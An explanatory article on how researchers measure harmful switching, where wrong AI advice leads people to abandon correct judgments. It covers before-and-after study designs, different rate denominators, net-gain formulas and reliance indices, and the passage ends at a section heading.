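# Measuring harmful switching: when AI advice overturns correct human judgments

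## What a harmful switch is and how it is recorded

A harmful switch occurs when a person judges a case correctly, sees wrong advice from an AI system and changes to a wrong answer. In a beneficial switch, correct advice leads a person to change a wrong answer to the correct one. Researchers count both to measure how AI advice harms the people who use it as well as how it helps them. Most counts come from experiments in which each participant answers the same case twice, once alone and once with the advice. These experiments now cover medicine, forecasting, forensic matching, hiring and general question answering.

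Suppose a junior doctor in a children's emergency department looks at an X-ray of a foot and notes, correctly, that there is no fracture. Fracture-detection software then draws a box around a growth zone of the fifth metatarsal, the long bone behind the little toe. In a child, that zone can look much like a crack. The doctor looks again, accepts the software's finding and records a fracture, so a healthy foot is put in a cast.

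In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors changed their readings for better and for worse. Three residents in Leipzig, with three months to two years of experience reporting children's X-rays, each read 1,672 examinations, first alone and then with the output of a commercial program, RBFracture. After seeing the output, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1 percent of cases and replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 1.5 percent. Over some 5,000 readings, that is roughly 205 corrections and 75 new errors. Accuracy rose by the difference, 2.6 percentage points, to about 90 percent.

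An evaluation that compared only accuracy with and without the software would have found just the 2.6-point gain. The gain would have been the same if the residents had corrected 2.6 percent of their readings and changed none from correct to incorrect, or if they had corrected 12.6 percent and made 10 percent incorrect. The difference might well matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software.

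The size of the accuracy gain also doesn't indicate the amount of harm. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, an experiment on lung nodules in CT scans, radiologists gave correct follow-up advice in 94 of 140 assessments alone and in 100 with AI. They switched to the correct advice seven times and away from it once. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists reading brain MRI with the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 128 of 500 diagnoses, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. Their accuracy rose by 16 points, far more than in the Leipzig or lung studies, but they also lost a correct answer in nearly 5 percent of cases, the highest rate of the three.

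### The before-and-after procedure

To see gains and losses separately, researchers need to know what each person thought before the advice arrived. In the before-and-after design, the participant first receives the case without any AI output and commits to an answer, called the first judgment. This answer must be final. In Leipzig, the residents recorded whether and where they saw a fracture, and the rules forbade them to edit that entry after the software's result appeared. Without such a rule, a participant could change the first answer to match the second, and the switch would be missing from the data.

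Many experimenters also ask for a confidence rating at this point, which helps to show what kind of judgment people change. When the Leipzig residents changed their minds after the software's advice, they had mostly been unsure already, with average confidence ratings between 1.4 and 2.1 on a four-point scale.

Next, the participant sees the advice and answers again, either keeping or revising the first judgment. The researchers then score the first judgment, the advice and the final answer against a reference standard, the best available account of the truth. This standard varies considerably between studies. Ziegner and colleagues combined the findings of two senior pediatric radiologists with follow-up images, the later clinical course and any surgical findings. They excluded 14 cases that remained uncertain. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable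 AI decision support tool*, asked 20 physicians to predict whether immunotherapy would control a patient's lung cancer, and checked the predictions against the patients' recorded outcomes.

Some tasks have no natural line between right and wrong answers, so researchers must draw one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumor cells. A change from 24 to 26 percent can therefore count as a harmful switch, even though a change from 60 to 90 percent cannot. By this rule, wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in about 7 percent of the 560 assisted assessments, although estimates overall moved closer to the true values.

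Psychologists developed the procedure with people as the advisors, and it goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). In a judge-advisor experiment, one participant, the judge, gives an initial answer, receives a recommendation from the advisor and then gives a final answer, for which the judge alone is responsible. AI researchers kept this arrangement but replaced the human advisor with a model. The earlier studies mostly measured how far people move toward advice. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move only about 30 percent of the way on average, although moving halfway would usually be sensible if the advice is well meant and independent. By that standard, people usually give advice too little weight. Researchers who count harmful switches instead measure how often people follow advice when they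 should not.

Studies also differ in the time between the two answers. The Leipzig residents saw the software's result immediately after their first answer. Rosbach and colleagues waited two weeks before showing the images again with AI estimates, so a fresh look at the images, as well as the advice, may have contributed to a changed answer.

### The eight possible paths

The first judgment, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences for each case. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) set out all eight in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* and counted them for 109 clinicians telling melanomas from harmless moles. The AI in that study gave a diagnosis with an explanation, and the readings were at least two weeks apart.

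| First judgment | AI advice | Final answer | Path | Cases in the melanoma study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Correct judgment confirmed | 795 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Correct judgment dropped despite agreement | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice resisted | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | **Harmful switch** | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | **Beneficial switch** | 199 |
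| Wrong | Right | Wrong | **Missed correction** | 160 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Error corrected despite wrong advice | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation | 131 |

A harmful switch can happen only when the first judgment is correct and the advice is wrong. The melanoma study had 146 such harm opportunities, and in 64 of them the clinician switched to the AI's answer. Accuracy over the whole set still rose from 66 to 73 percent, because beneficial switches were three times as common as harmful ones. It could have risen much further, because in 160 cases the clinician kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI's was correct.

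It is odd that clinicians dropped a correct diagnosis in 58 cases where the AI agreed with them, almost as many cases as there were harmful switches. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have put the clinicians off. The gap between readings seems at least as likely a cause, since people often read a borderline image differently the second time. A small observation in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) supports this explanation. Ten students made yes-or-no decisions, saw a model's advice straight afterwards and could then revise, and none of them changed an answer that the advice supported. In the main study, participants saw advice only when it contradicted them, which saved time but left half of the eight paths unobserved.

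One of the paths lost in this way, false confirmation, does harm without any switch. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for wrong advice that supports a wrong first judgment. It cites a study of physicians who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with AI help. Almost none of them reconsidered a mistake that matched the AI's advice, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study. The physicians had made these mistakes before they saw any advice, so the AI didn't cause them. The harm comes afterwards. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, pathologists generally grew more confident when the AI's estimate matched theirs, and a doctor who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague.

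In an AI-first design, where the person sees the advice before giving any answer, false confirmations and harmful switches look the same because both end in a wrong answer that agrees with wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) makes this its main criticism of earlier research, since a single answer given with AI support cannot separate the effect of the advice from what the person would have answered anyway. In the melanoma counts, clinicians were wrong after wrong advice in 195 cases, but they had been right beforehand in only 64 of those, about a third. An AI-first design could not have distinguished those 64 cases from the rest.

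Many researchers use "over-reliance" for any acceptance of wrong advice, whatever the person thought first. Those who do separate cases by the person's initial judgment have given the harmful switch several names, including "incorrect AI reliance", "detrimental over-reliance", "false conflict error" and, in medicine, an accepted "negative consultation".

### What a harmful switch is not

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds, to discount information that contradicts it. This tendency can't be observed in a single case, but a harmful switch can, and Rosbach and colleagues, in *Stuck on Suggestions*, use the frequency of harmful switches as their measure of automation bias. The measure is practical but debatable. A doctor who gives a usually reliable program exactly the weight it deserves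 will still sometimes make a harmful switch when the program is wrong. Someone who accepts every suggestion will also make no harmful switches as long as the program is right.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that reliance is a behavior and does not change in step with trust, because people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. Consistent with this, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They left wrong suggestions uncorrected more often if they viewed AI favorably, but also if making a correction took extra effort. A trust score would have captured only the first influence. It would also fail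 to identify people who report great trust in a system mainly because its answers match their own.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the standard terms "error of commission" for following wrong advice and "error of omission" for failing to act because the system gave no alert. Harmful switches are errors of commission, but they can also happen when the system flags nothing. RBFracture missed 60 of the 936 fractures in Leipzig. A resident who had marked one of these and then removed the mark after seeing that the program had flagged nothing made a harmful switch, because a blank result on an image the program has processed amounts to advice that the bone is intact. A nurse who never checks a patient because no alarm has sounded has not made a harmful switch, because there was no first judgment to overturn. A before-and-after experiment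 will not catch this lapse, since it makes everyone look at every case first.

### How common the design is

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments on appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. They kept 22 studies out of 729 search results from 2018 onward. Twenty of these studies asked participants for a first judgment before showing them the advice. Four used an AI-first design, often alongside the judgment-first design in the same paper.

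The proportion does not describe experiments with AI advice in general, because Raees and Papangelis included only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or the number of changed answers. Several of the qualifying measures cannot be calculated without a first judgment, so the selection favored the before-and-after design.

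Twenty of the 22 studies also relied on lay participants or crowd workers, people who do short online tasks for pay, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a working system. Half of the studies list recruiting laypeople for tasks outside their expertise as a limitation. This matters particularly for harmful switches because Raees and Papangelis note that people without expertise in a task rely more on AI advice, especially as the task gets harder. A crowd worker who abandons a correct guess about an unfamiliar problem gives up much less than a radiologist who abandons a correct diagnosis, and probably does so more readily.

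## Counting switches: the rates, their denominators and the net gain

Two research teams can record the same harmful switches and report very different rates if they divide by different totals. In an invented example, a person and an AI system judge the same 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, such as fracture or no fracture. The person answers first, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer.

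| Who is right at first | Cases | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Only the person | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Only the AI | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 130 | 770 |

Of 1,000 cases, the person alone is right in 70 percent and the AI in 80 percent. With the advice, the person is right in 77 percent. The 100 cases in which only the person is right are the harm opportunities, and in 30 of them the person makes a harmful switch to the AI's wrong answer. In the 200 cases in which only the AI is right, the person switches to the correct answer in 100 (beneficial switches) and stays wrong in the other 100 (missed corrections).

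### Four rates for the same 30 switches

| Harmful switches divided by | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 3% | How much harm the advice does across the whole workload |
| The 700 correct first judgments | 4.3% | How often a correct answer is lost once the AI has been consulted |
| The 100 harm opportunities | 30% | How often wrong advice wins over a person who was right |
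| The 130 switches | 23% | How often a changed answer is a change for the worse |

A hospital that reads 20,000 X-rays a year would use the 3 percent to estimate that it would lose 600 correct readings. A supervisor who checks only the reports that doctors changed after seeing the software would care more about the 23 percent, the share of those changes that were mistakes. The 4.3 percent is the risk that a doctor with a correct diagnosis will switch to a wrong one after consulting the software, although the doctor can't know at the time that the first diagnosis is correct.

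Only the strict harmful switch rate, 30 percent, isolates how the person responds to wrong advice. The other three rates also depend on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose its developers fix half of the errors that created the harm opportunities, and the person behaves as before. There are now 50 harm opportunities and 15 harmful switches. Harmful switches fall to 1.5 percent of all cases, 2.1 percent of correct first judgments and 13 percent of switches, but they are still 30 percent of harm opportunities. Similarly, a rate of 3 percent of all cases could come from a fairly careful person with a poor AI or from a much more credulous person with a better one.

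Published rates of harmful switching can have different denominators, which makes direct comparisons misleading. The Leipzig residents who read children's X-rays made harmful switches in 1.5 percent of all cases, while the clinicians in the melanoma study made them in 44 percent of harm opportunities. As a share of all 1,508 cases, the melanoma clinicians' rate was 4.2 percent, which is less than three times the Leipzig rate, rather than almost thirty times. Even with the same denominator, we can't tell which group was better at resisting wrong advice without knowing how often a Leipzig resident was right when the software was wrong.

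Some researchers use another denominator, all cases with wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of such trials without explanations and in 37.7 percent with them. The remaining trials can include ones in which the participant was wrong from the start, so they don't all show advice overturning a correct answer. In the invented example, the person resisted wrong advice in 70 percent of harm opportunities, but the equivalent figure is 35 percent, 70 cases out of 200, because the denominator also includes 100 cases in which the person was already wrong.

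When a task has more than two possible answers, a user who switches to a wrong recommendation may not have been right to begin with. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, look only at cases in which the user's first answer differs from the AI's, and define over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that users then adopt. Their science quiz offers two options, so anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI must be right, and over-reliance equals the harmful switch rate. Their medical task offers four diagnoses, so a doctor can switch from one wrong diagnosis to another, which adds to over-reliance without losing a correct answer. They found that doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. Because these figures can include switches between wrong diagnoses, they are related to harmful switch rates but not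 equivalent to them.

### The net gain

Whether advice helps overall depends on the harmful switch rate, the beneficial switch rate and how often each kind of switch is possible. Four symbols are enough to write this down:

- *a* is the share of all cases that are harm opportunities (10 percent in the example).
- *b* is the share in which only the AI is right (20 percent).
- *h* is the harmful switch rate (30 percent).
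- *g* is the beneficial switch rate (50 percent).

Let *c* be the share of cases in which both are right. The person alone then has an accuracy of *c* + *a*, and the AI alone has *c* + *b*. The person with the AI, or the team, keeps *c*, keeps the harm opportunities that did not end in a switch, and adds the beneficial switches, which gives *c* + *a*(1 − *h*) + *bg*. Subtracting the first two accuracies from the third removes *c*:

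- Team minus human = *bg* − *ah*
- Team minus AI = *a*(1 − *h*) − *b*(1 − *g*)

The first difference is the net gain, which is beneficial switches minus harmful switches, or 10 − 3 = 7 percentage points in the example. The second is the correct answers the person kept despite wrong advice (7 percent of cases) minus the missed corrections (10 percent), so the team ends up 3 points below the AI.

Complementary performance means that the team is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone, so both differences must be positive. It is enough to compare the team with the more accurate of the two, because a team that beats that one also beats the other. If the AI is more accurate, *a*(1 − *h*) must exceed *b*(1 − *g*). If the person is more accurate, *bg* must exceed *ah*.

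For the invented pair, improving on the person is easy because the AI is right in two out of three disagreements. Someone who accepted half of its correct advice could accept all of its wrong advice and still score 70 percent, the same as alone. Beating the AI is far harder. With the harmful switch rate at 30 percent, the person would have to accept correct advice in more than 65 percent of the cases where only the AI is right, instead of 50 percent. If that acceptance rate stayed at 50 percent, eliminating harmful switches would bring the team only to 80 percent, the same as the AI. Here the 100 missed corrections are a bigger obstacle than the 30 harmful switches.

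The formulas also show why following the AI more often can't produce complementary performance by itself. If people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, then *g* equals *h*, and the team's accuracy lies somewhere between the person's and the AI's. To beat both, people must accept correct advice at a higher rate than wrong advice. The person in the example switched in 43.3 percent of disagreements. Switching at that rate regardless of who was right would have raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The actual gain was 7 points, so telling good advice from bad contributed the other 2.7. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow an AI from how well they recognize when they should.

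An experiment with hotel reviews comes close to the case of equal rates. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 16 reviews was genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Participants who saw no explanations switched to correct advice 29.6 percent of the time and to wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time, so they barely distinguished between them. They were more accurate than the AI, at 55.5 percent against 50 percent. If both rates had been exactly 29 percent, the formula would give a loss of 1.6 percentage points, close to the actual loss of 1.56.

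The model's normal accuracy was 86 percent, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) did the same with 24 reviews and a model of equal accuracy. This is sensible for estimating the harmful switch rate, since it supplies plenty of harm opportunities. But it also fixes *a* and *b*, and the net gain depends on them. If the participants in the hotel experiment had kept their two switch rates while using the model at its normal accuracy, and their errors had been unrelated to the model's, their accuracy would have risen by about 9 points. People might respond differently to a more accurate advisor, but the sign of the net gain in such an experiment is weak evidence of whether the system would help in ordinary use.

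The formulas assume that there are only two possible answers, so exactly one side is right in every disagreement. They still work with more answers, as long as people always end up with either their own first answer or the AI's. The formulas also assume that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. This almost held in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), where participants changed their answers in only 6 of 375 such cases. It did not hold in the melanoma study, where the clinicians' switches amount to a net gain of 9.0 points but accuracy rose by only 6.4, because the clinicians also dropped correct diagnoses that the AI supported.

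The net gain also gives every switch the same weight, which is rarely right in medicine. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan. In the example, the advice would do more harm than good if the average harmful switch caused more than 3.3 times the harm that the average beneficial switch prevented.

### Switch and agreement fractions

Many experiments on AI advice do not report harmful and beneficial switches separately. They report how often people went along with the AI. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), an influential early example, measured laypeople's trust partly by how often they revised their predictions to match a model's. Two measures of this kind are common:

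- The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. In the example it is 83 percent: 700 cases in which the two agreed from the start, plus 130 switches.
- The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. Here it is 130 out of 300, or 43.3 percent.

The agreement fraction makes the AI look more influential than it is, because in most cases of agreement the person had already chosen the same answer before seeing the advice. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) calls switching the stricter measure of trust because participants have to change their answer deliberately. For numerical answers, the counterpart of the switch fraction is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. When there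 are only two possible answers, the weight of advice in any disagreement is either 0 or 1, and its average is the switch fraction.

Neither the switch fraction nor the agreement fraction depends on who was right. With the same two fractions as in the example, the team would have reached 83 percent accuracy if all 130 switches had been beneficial, but fallen to 63 percent if 100 had been harmful and 30 beneficial. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants switched in 42.9 percent of disagreements, almost the same as in the example, but this doesn't establish whether the advice helped them. *Why not both?* (2023), which tested several ways of presenting a model's uncertainty, hints that more switching can come with a smaller gain in accuracy. Participants switched in 45 percent of disagreements in one condition and 37 percent in another, but switching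 raised accuracy by 15 percent in the first and 25 percent in the second. There were too few disagreements for the statistical tests to detect significant differences.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) make the same point about agreement in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, using an example of ten decisions in which the AI gets seven right. Someone who follows seven of its ten recommendations can be 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent accurate, depending on which seven they follow. The paper describes two hypothetical kinds of explanation that both raise accuracy from 50 to 60 percent, one by reducing agreement to 30 percent and the other by increasing it to 90 percent.

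One proposed index, Q, measures the quality of reliance separately from its amount. It runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given level of agreement with the AI to 1 for the best. If the AI is 80 percent accurate and people agree with it 83 percent of the time, their accuracy can range from 63 to 97 percent, so the example's 77 percent gives a Q of 0.41. Q doesn't require a judgment made before seeing the advice, so researchers can use it in studies that show the advice first. Without that initial judgment, however, Q can't separate harmful switches from mistakes the person had already made alone.

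### Separate rates for correct and wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the pair of measures that corresponds most closely to the two switch rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the number of beneficial switches divided by the number of cases in which only the AI was right, so it equals *g*. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of harm opportunities in which the person keeps the correct answer, or 1 − *h*. The example gives a RAIR of 50 percent and an RSR of 70 percent. A perfect user would score 100 percent on both, but Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to do so, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could recognize.

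They call the pair of rates the "appropriateness of reliance" and reserve "appropriate reliance" for results that achieve complementary performance. By that standard, the person in the example does not rely appropriately on the AI, despite gaining 7 points from it. The terms are easy to mix up. In the 2023 paper, only appropriate reliance is all-or-nothing, but Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, criticize the appropriateness of reliance as uninformative because it can only be 0 or 1.

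Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree at first. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. When a task has more than two possible answers, the rates also leave out cases in which the person and the AI disagree but are both wrong. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. If a participant chose a cold, the AI suggested influenza and the patient had dengue, the case would count toward neither rate, whatever the participant did next.

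Reporting the rates separately can show where an improvement comes from. In the hotel experiment, a second group saw the AI's answer with the words that had influenced it highlighted. Their accuracy rose by 2.45 points after the advice, while accuracy fell by 1.56 points in the group without explanations. RAIR was higher with highlighting, at 38.9 percent against 29.6. RSR was slightly lower, at 69.5 percent against 71.9, a difference well within chance. The explanations led people to accept more good advice, but there was no sign that they prevented harmful switches.

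The two rates do not measure how often each kind of case occurs. A RAIR of 50 percent and an RSR of 70 percent produce a 7-point gain in the example, but they would produce a loss if harm opportunities were more than five-thirds as common as the cases in which only the AI was right. Calculating the net value therefore also requires *a* and *b*.

A single figure that takes them into account is accuracy with initial disagreement, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports alongside RAIR and RSR. It is the share of initial disagreements that end in a correct answer. In the example it is 170 out of 300, or 56.7 percent. On the same 300 cases the person alone scores 33.3 percent and the AI 66.7 percent, so the person gained from the advice but would have gained more by always following it. The measure does not separate harmful switches from beneficial ones, though. A person who never made a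 harmful switch and accepted 35 percent of the correct advice would also score 56.7 percent, and so would one who made a harmful switch at every opportunity and accepted 85 percent of the correct advice.

Raees and Papangelis found little consensus among the 22 studies they reviewed on which measures to use: 13 reported over-reliance, 10 reported RAIR and 9 RSR. Over-reliance can itself be calculated in different ways. In the example, it is 65 percent if it means accepting wrong advice regardless of the first judgment (130 of 200 cases), but 30 percent if it is measured only among cases where the person initially disagreed with the wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates acceptance only among disagreements. For data without a first judgment, it estimates this rate by comparing the group that saw advice with a control group.

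### Dominance and influence

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, start from the idea of technology dominance, the influence that an AI system can exert on human decisions. They divide it into a harmful component, automation bias, and a beneficial one, algorithm appreciation. The later paper by Campagner and colleagues, which shares several of its authors, expresses automation bias as an odds ratio. Let *H* be the number of harmful switches, *R* the number of times the person resisted wrong advice after a correct first judgment, and *N* the number of all cases:

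- Automation bias ratio = [*H* / (*N* − *H*)] × [(*N* − *R*) / *R*]

In the example, this is (30/970) × (930/70), or 0.41. A similar ratio measures "self-anchoring bias", the tendency to stick with one's own wrong answer, by comparing missed corrections with beneficial switches. The example has 100 of each, so the ratio is 1.

An automation bias ratio above 1 means that wrong advice overturned more correct judgments than it left unchanged. Campagner and colleagues write that the ratio equals 1 when RSR is 0, but their formula gives 1 when RSR is 50 percent. As RSR approaches 0, the ratio grows without limit. The name can also mislead, because harmful switches need not be rare when the ratio is well below 1. In the example, the ratio is 0.41, although the person gives way in three out of ten harm opportunities.

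Campagner and colleagues prefer this ratio to RSR partly because it uses all *N* cases instead of only the harm opportunities, which they say can reduce statistical uncertainty. This advantage seems doubtful. The 900 other cases contain no information about how the person reacts to wrong advice when their own judgment was right, yet they affect the result. If the same 30 harmful switches and 70 successful refusals came from a set of 200 cases, the ratio would drop from 0.41 to 0.33. A larger denominator also doesn't make a rate more precise relative to its size. If all the cases are independent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 9 points for the harmful switch rate of 30 percent and about 1 point for the 3 percent rate across all cases, which is roughly a third of each rate.

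The same framework includes a number of other indices. Several need only the counts in the example:

| Index | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance strength | All changed answers, divided by all recommendations | 0.13 |
| Dominance orientation | Changes to a correct answer minus changes to a wrong one, divided by all changes | 0.54 |
| Deference strength | Changes to the AI's answer, divided by all recommendations | 0.13 |
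| Deference orientation | Changes to correct advice minus changes to wrong advice, divided by all changes | 0.54 |
| Error rate in agreement | Wrong final answers that match the AI's, divided by all final answers that match it | 0.16 |
| AI decision impact | Odds of an error without the AI, divided by the odds with it | 1.43 |

The dominance and deference scores are equal here only because the person never changes an answer that the AI supports. Campagner and colleagues note that other researchers call deference strength the "switch fraction", but the denominators differ. The same switches make up 13 percent of all recommendations and 43.3 percent of disagreements. A weakness of the orientation scores is that they don't reflect the number of switches. Ten beneficial and three harmful switches would give the same 0.54 as 100 and 30. AI decision impact uses only the two accuracies, so 70 beneficial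 switches and no harmful ones would also give 1.43.

Another index, the team AI effect, divides the accuracy gain by the spread in participants' unaided error rates, so it can't be worked out from the totals in the example. A 7-point gain would count as large in a group of similar ability and small in a group that mixed novices with experts, even if the advice changed the same number of answers. Campagner and colleagues use this effect to estimate how many assisted decisions it takes to avoid one error. A simpler estimate is the inverse of the net gain, which is about 14 decisions in the example. Over those 14 decisions, the person makes an average of 1.4 beneficial switches and 0.4 harmful ones.

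Their influence index measures how far the advice pulls people toward the AI. It is the agreement between the final answers and the AI's, corrected for chance matches, minus the same figure for the first judgments. In the example, if both answers are equally common, corrected agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.66, so the index is 0.26. Like the switch fraction, it would stay the same if more of the switches were harmful.

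Campagner and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance differs from the one Schemmer and colleagues define. It adds up beneficial switches, successful refusals of wrong advice and errors corrected despite wrong advice, and divides the sum by all cases. It also counts cases in which the answer stays the same, if the person and the AI are both right and the person becomes more confident, or if both are wrong and the person becomes less confident. This is a reasonable way to capture influence that a count of switches misses, such as the false reassurance a doctor gets from an AI that makes the same mistake. But it lets confidence ratings dominate the result. In the example, beneficial switches and successful refusals contribute 0.17, but the score could be anything from 0.17 to 0.87 for the same set of answers, depending on how confidence changes in the other 700 cases.

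The last index in the framework, appropriate influence, compares this score with its expected value if the person's and the AI's decisions were independent. It equals 1 for perfect reliance, 0 for a result no better than chance and less than 0 for anything worse. It can be negative even when the advice helps. Campagner and colleagues applied it to four medical studies and found it was below 0 in three, although clinicians made fewer errors with the AI in all four.

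## Whether a harmful switch is an error of judgment

To identify harmful switches, researchers use information that the person didn't have. A doctor who disagrees with the software doesn't yet know which is right, and switching may be the better bet even when it turns out badly. The usual definitions, which von Felten and colleagues also adopt, count every harmful switch as over-reliance. Critics object that this means judging people in hindsight.

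In the 1,000-case example, the person and the AI disagree in 300 cases, and the AI is right in 200 of them. If the person can't tell these 200 from the other 100, the best policy is to follow the AI every time. This raises accuracy from 77 to 80 percent, but all 100 harm opportunities become harmful switches, so the harmful switch rate rises from 30 to 100 percent. Following the AI in a random two-thirds of disagreements, to match how often it is right, would produce fewer harmful switches, but accuracy would be only 76.7 percent.

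Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice proved correct, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better. Measures of team performance are outcome-graded. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that people can't use these measures when deciding whom to rely on, because calculating them requires the correct answers.

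### Grading the decision

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman calculate how good a strategy is. They treat the final decision as a choice between the person's first judgment and the AI's answer, and score it by its payoff. The payoff can be simple accuracy, or it can penalize some errors more than others.

To apply the framework to the example, we have to add something that the person can see. Suppose that half of the 300 disagreements are about X-rays of wrists and half about X-rays of feet. The AI is right in 135 of the 150 wrist cases, but in only 65 of the 150 foot cases. The calculation then has five steps:

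1. **Reliance level.** This is the switch fraction under another name, so here it is 43.3 percent (130 switches in 300 disagreements).
2. **Rational baseline.** This is the best score possible for someone who always follows the same source. Always following the AI gives 80 percent.
3. **Rational benchmark.** An ideal decision-maker knows the odds for each kind of case and picks the answer more likely to be right. That means following the AI on wrists and the person on feet, which gives 82 percent. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 50 percent.
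4. **Benchmark at the person's own reliance level.** If the ideal decision-maker could switch only 130 times, all the switches would be on wrists, and accuracy would be 80.4 percent.
5. **The two losses.** The person's 77 percent is 5 points below the benchmark. Of these, 1.6 points are reliance loss, which comes from switching too rarely (82 − 80.4). The other 3.4 points are discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases (80.4 − 77).

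Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 2 points, because combining the two sources can improve on the better one alone by at most that much.

By this standard, the person relies on the AI too little, despite making 30 harmful switches. Even the ideal decision-maker would make 15 through bad luck, on the wrists where the AI happened to be wrong. At most 15 of the person's harmful switches can be explained this way. The others were on feet, where the person's own answer was more likely to be right, so at least half of the harmful switches were errors of judgment even when assessed without hindsight.

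Scoring by payoff also distinguishes small errors of judgment from large ones, which a count of harmful switches treats alike. A person who switches when the AI's answer is only slightly less likely to be right than their own gives up almost nothing on average, while someone who switches against odds of 20 to 1 gives up a lot.

The odds are hard to find because real cases aren't neatly sorted into wrists and feet, and an experiment may contain hundreds of different texts or images. Guo and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the benchmark. One treats every distinct case as its own kind, which can amount to telling the ideal decision-maker the answer and so reintroduces hindsight. The other groups similar cases, which tends to set the benchmark too low. The researchers used the first method for their main results and report that the second supported the same conclusions.

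### Three experiments reanalyzed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan (2019) had people detect fake hotel reviews with different amounts of AI support, and concluded that accuracy and trust both rose as people received more information from the AI. The reanalysis showed that always following the AI would have outperformed the participants in every condition. Even the ideal decision-maker would have gained only slightly from the human judgments, so the experiment was a poor test of complementary performance. The framework also helped explain why people did better when they saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of influential words. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group shown the accuracy.

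The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The teams achieved complementary performance, but explanations didn't improve it, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so persuading them to trust the AI less in general would hardly have helped.

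Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked participants to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others answered first and could revise after seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought how much people relied on the AI closer to the right level without helping them recognize which advice to accept.

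### When the person and the AI share evidence

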